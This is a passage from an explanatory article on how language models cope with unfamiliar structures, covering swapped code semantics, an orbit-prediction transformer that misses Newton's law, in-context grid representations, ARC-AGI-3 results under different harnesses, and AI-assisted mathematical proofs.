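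Written reasoning helped Ministral greatly with new symbols but added only four points when the meanings were swapped. Missed divisions by zero may account for much of the remaining error. Under the swapped rules, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero that stops the program, whereas in ordinary code it is a harmless multiplication. A model that missed every division by zero but made no other mistakes would score 83%, slightly above the best scores with swapped meanings. Marinov and colleagues report that models detected division by zero less well when the meanings were swapped.

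The results were worse on longer programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen scored 89% with the usual meanings and 58% with the swapped ones. The study covered only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so it does not show how the strongest current systems would do.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In these puzzles and programs, the models had a response that no longer applied. A model can also lack the structure that a new task requires, even after learning its original task almost perfectly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler found geometric patterns that predict planets' positions. Newton's laws later explained those patterns and also applied to problems unrelated to planets.

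The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, including for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

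The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of predictions, to find out which law the model was following. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect on the force. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

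The force task was harder for the transformer than for this simple method. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but also needs more force to accelerate. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the positions reveal very little about it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying the true force at two moments of each test orbit. The masses are constant within an orbit, so the force then varies only with distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its force law was still wrong, so the missing masses probably don't fully explain the error.

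In a broader test that did not involve force, the researchers made 100 small datasets, labelling the orbits in each by a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset. If the model had organised orbits by those quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits with similar values. Often they did not, and they sometimes gave similar answers for orbits with very different values.

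Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models may instead learn the distinctions their original task needs and blur the others. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so training a model to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. When Vafa and colleagues trained a move-predicting model to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Models also tended to give more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards whose legal moves differed.

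Representations learned for one task can still help with another. After learning to predict Othello moves, a transformer could be trained to say which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Whether transfer works depends on how much of what the new task needs was also useful for the old one.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the large reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law. That law was certainly in the models' training data, so their problem was more like that of the students who remembered the fortress story but did not connect it with the tumour problem. The test covered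 only five solar systems, and all three models now have much stronger successors.

### Structures learned from a prompt

The orbit model's codes came from training. A model might cope better with a new structure if it could form a code for it while reading the prompt. In an invented example, nine words have fixed places in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | door | fish |
| king | salt | road |
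| moon | tree | cup |

The words are arranged on a grid, but the model sees only a long walk from word to neighbouring word, such as "lamp king salt door fish road cup". It then sees two examples of a rule, "lamp → moon" and "door → tree", and has to complete "fish →". The rule is to move two places down, so the answer is "cup". Because the walk never steps directly from "fish" to "cup", the model has to use the grid's layout.

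Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models tasks of this kind with lines of 16 or 25 words and grids of four by four or five by five. As the walk got longer, the models' activations came to reflect the hidden layout. They measured this partly by the correlation between

- the distance between two words' activations, and
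- the number of steps between the two words in the hidden layout.

This correlation rose during the walk, even though the words had no connection outside the prompt. The models had therefore formed a new representation of an arbitrary structure without any change to their weights.

The models were much less able to use the layout than to represent it. When the next word of the walk came immediately, they reliably chose a valid neighbour. When they had to answer in a separate reply, after a few formatting tokens, they often failed, although the layout was just as clear in their activations. On the rule task, the better scores were around 40%, on the smaller grid. If the rule moves only one place, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would already score about 30% on a grid.

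The models could often learn the rule. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75% on the smaller grid. The models were weaker at carrying the layout over to the examples, where the words' activations reflected it less accurately than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that researchers can detect them but the model does not use them for the task.

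Models that write out their reasoning did better, but not reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success with lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models reached the maximum score, so they too could work out the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. Removing the written reasoning consistently made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but sometimes made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially better.

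These results come from models released in 2025. They suggest a reason writing things down could matter so much. Once the layout is written out, a model can reread it like any other instruction and no longer depends on an internal representation that fades between the walk and the question.

### Games that do not state their rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar over hundreds of moves. A player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, built the games only from what it calls core knowledge, so they require no specialist learning, and people can solve all of them. The games combine these familiar elements through new rules.

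Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly perfect within the year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports spring scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows autumn results from ARC Prize's results page and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

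| Model | Date of result or listing | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person tested. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Because it could describe the game in terms it already had and plan from that description, it did not need a stored strategy for the game as a whole.

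Smaller or cheaper models have not made the same jump. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, listed on 17 October, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5, listed on 7 October, scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82%. The solver sees examples of each hidden rule in the two older benchmarks, but in ARC-AGI-3 it has to produce its own evidence by choosing what to try. Models also did worst at this when they had to learn small invented programming languages.

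### New mathematics

Games with hidden rules are new to the player, but someone designed them and knows the solution. When a model solves an open problem in mathematics, no complete solution exists for it to remember, though the parts of the solution may still be familiar.

Faisal reports that in 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, and that OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an external force. Because the first proof was joint work, it is weaker evidence of what Claude could have done alone.

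ARC Prize's organisers think these proofs and ARC-AGI-3 both require setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. In their view, the past year showed that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Their next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

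OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows that success on one kind of new problem may reveal little about performance on another. According to OpenAI, it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. The conjecture states that in any network that cutting a single link would not split, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces do this, for example, because each edge borders two faces. The same model did very badly on the simple two-dimensional games of ARC-AGI-3 when it ran in the official harness.

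### Building a new response from familiar parts

Factors outside the model's weights largely explain that contrast. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Under those conditions, no leading model had got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history, which did not change any abstract representations it had learned in training.

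GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the provider adapter, the same change raised it only from 98.4% to 98.6%. A model that keeps what it has already worked out gains little from more reasoning at each step, presumably because it no longer has to rediscover the rules.

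Keeping and checking intermediate results can matter more than having the right response stored. Suppose a model can perform 20 operations, and a problem requires a particular sequence of six. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences, so the right one was probably not in its training data. Testing only complete sequences may take millions of attempts, whereas checking each step before choosing the next takes at most 20 × 6 = 120.

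The example shows how a system can produce a response that none of its stored codes contains, although real problems rarely give such clear feedback and a good model does not choose its steps blindly. The codes supply the operations and make some of them look more promising than others. The system records what it has tried in written reasoning, searches through different combinations, and uses feedback to reject the ones that fail. The coding agents that wrote Python generators for Brainfuck worked in much the same way.

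This approach does not require the largest models. The first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, awarded for work up to the end of June, went to The Duck, which ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open model that writes and runs Python, treating each game as an interactive coding problem. Its team, Tufa Labs, later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. All the winning systems can run offline, so they do not depend on the large commercial models. The winning research paper describes a related method, in which a model uses code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

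Not every task provides feedback, however. A game shows what an action did, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and anyone can confirm that a point lies on a curve by putting its coordinates into the equation. The altered riddles have no such check. A model that answers "grandfather, father and son" gets no error message, and unless it counts the fish again, nothing prompts it to look for another answer. Writing out more reasoning may even take it further from the right answer, since Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that models over-elaborated as well as recalling the wrong solution.

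Negative transfer may therefore be harder to correct than a lack of experience with a new structure. Failed moves soon show a player that they don't understand a game, but a solver who mistakes one puzzle for another gets an answer and a plausible explanation, with no feedback that they are wrong. One remedy is to create that feedback, for instance by checking the answer against the question. Three people with one fish each account for only three of the four fish, which the model can already count well enough to detect.
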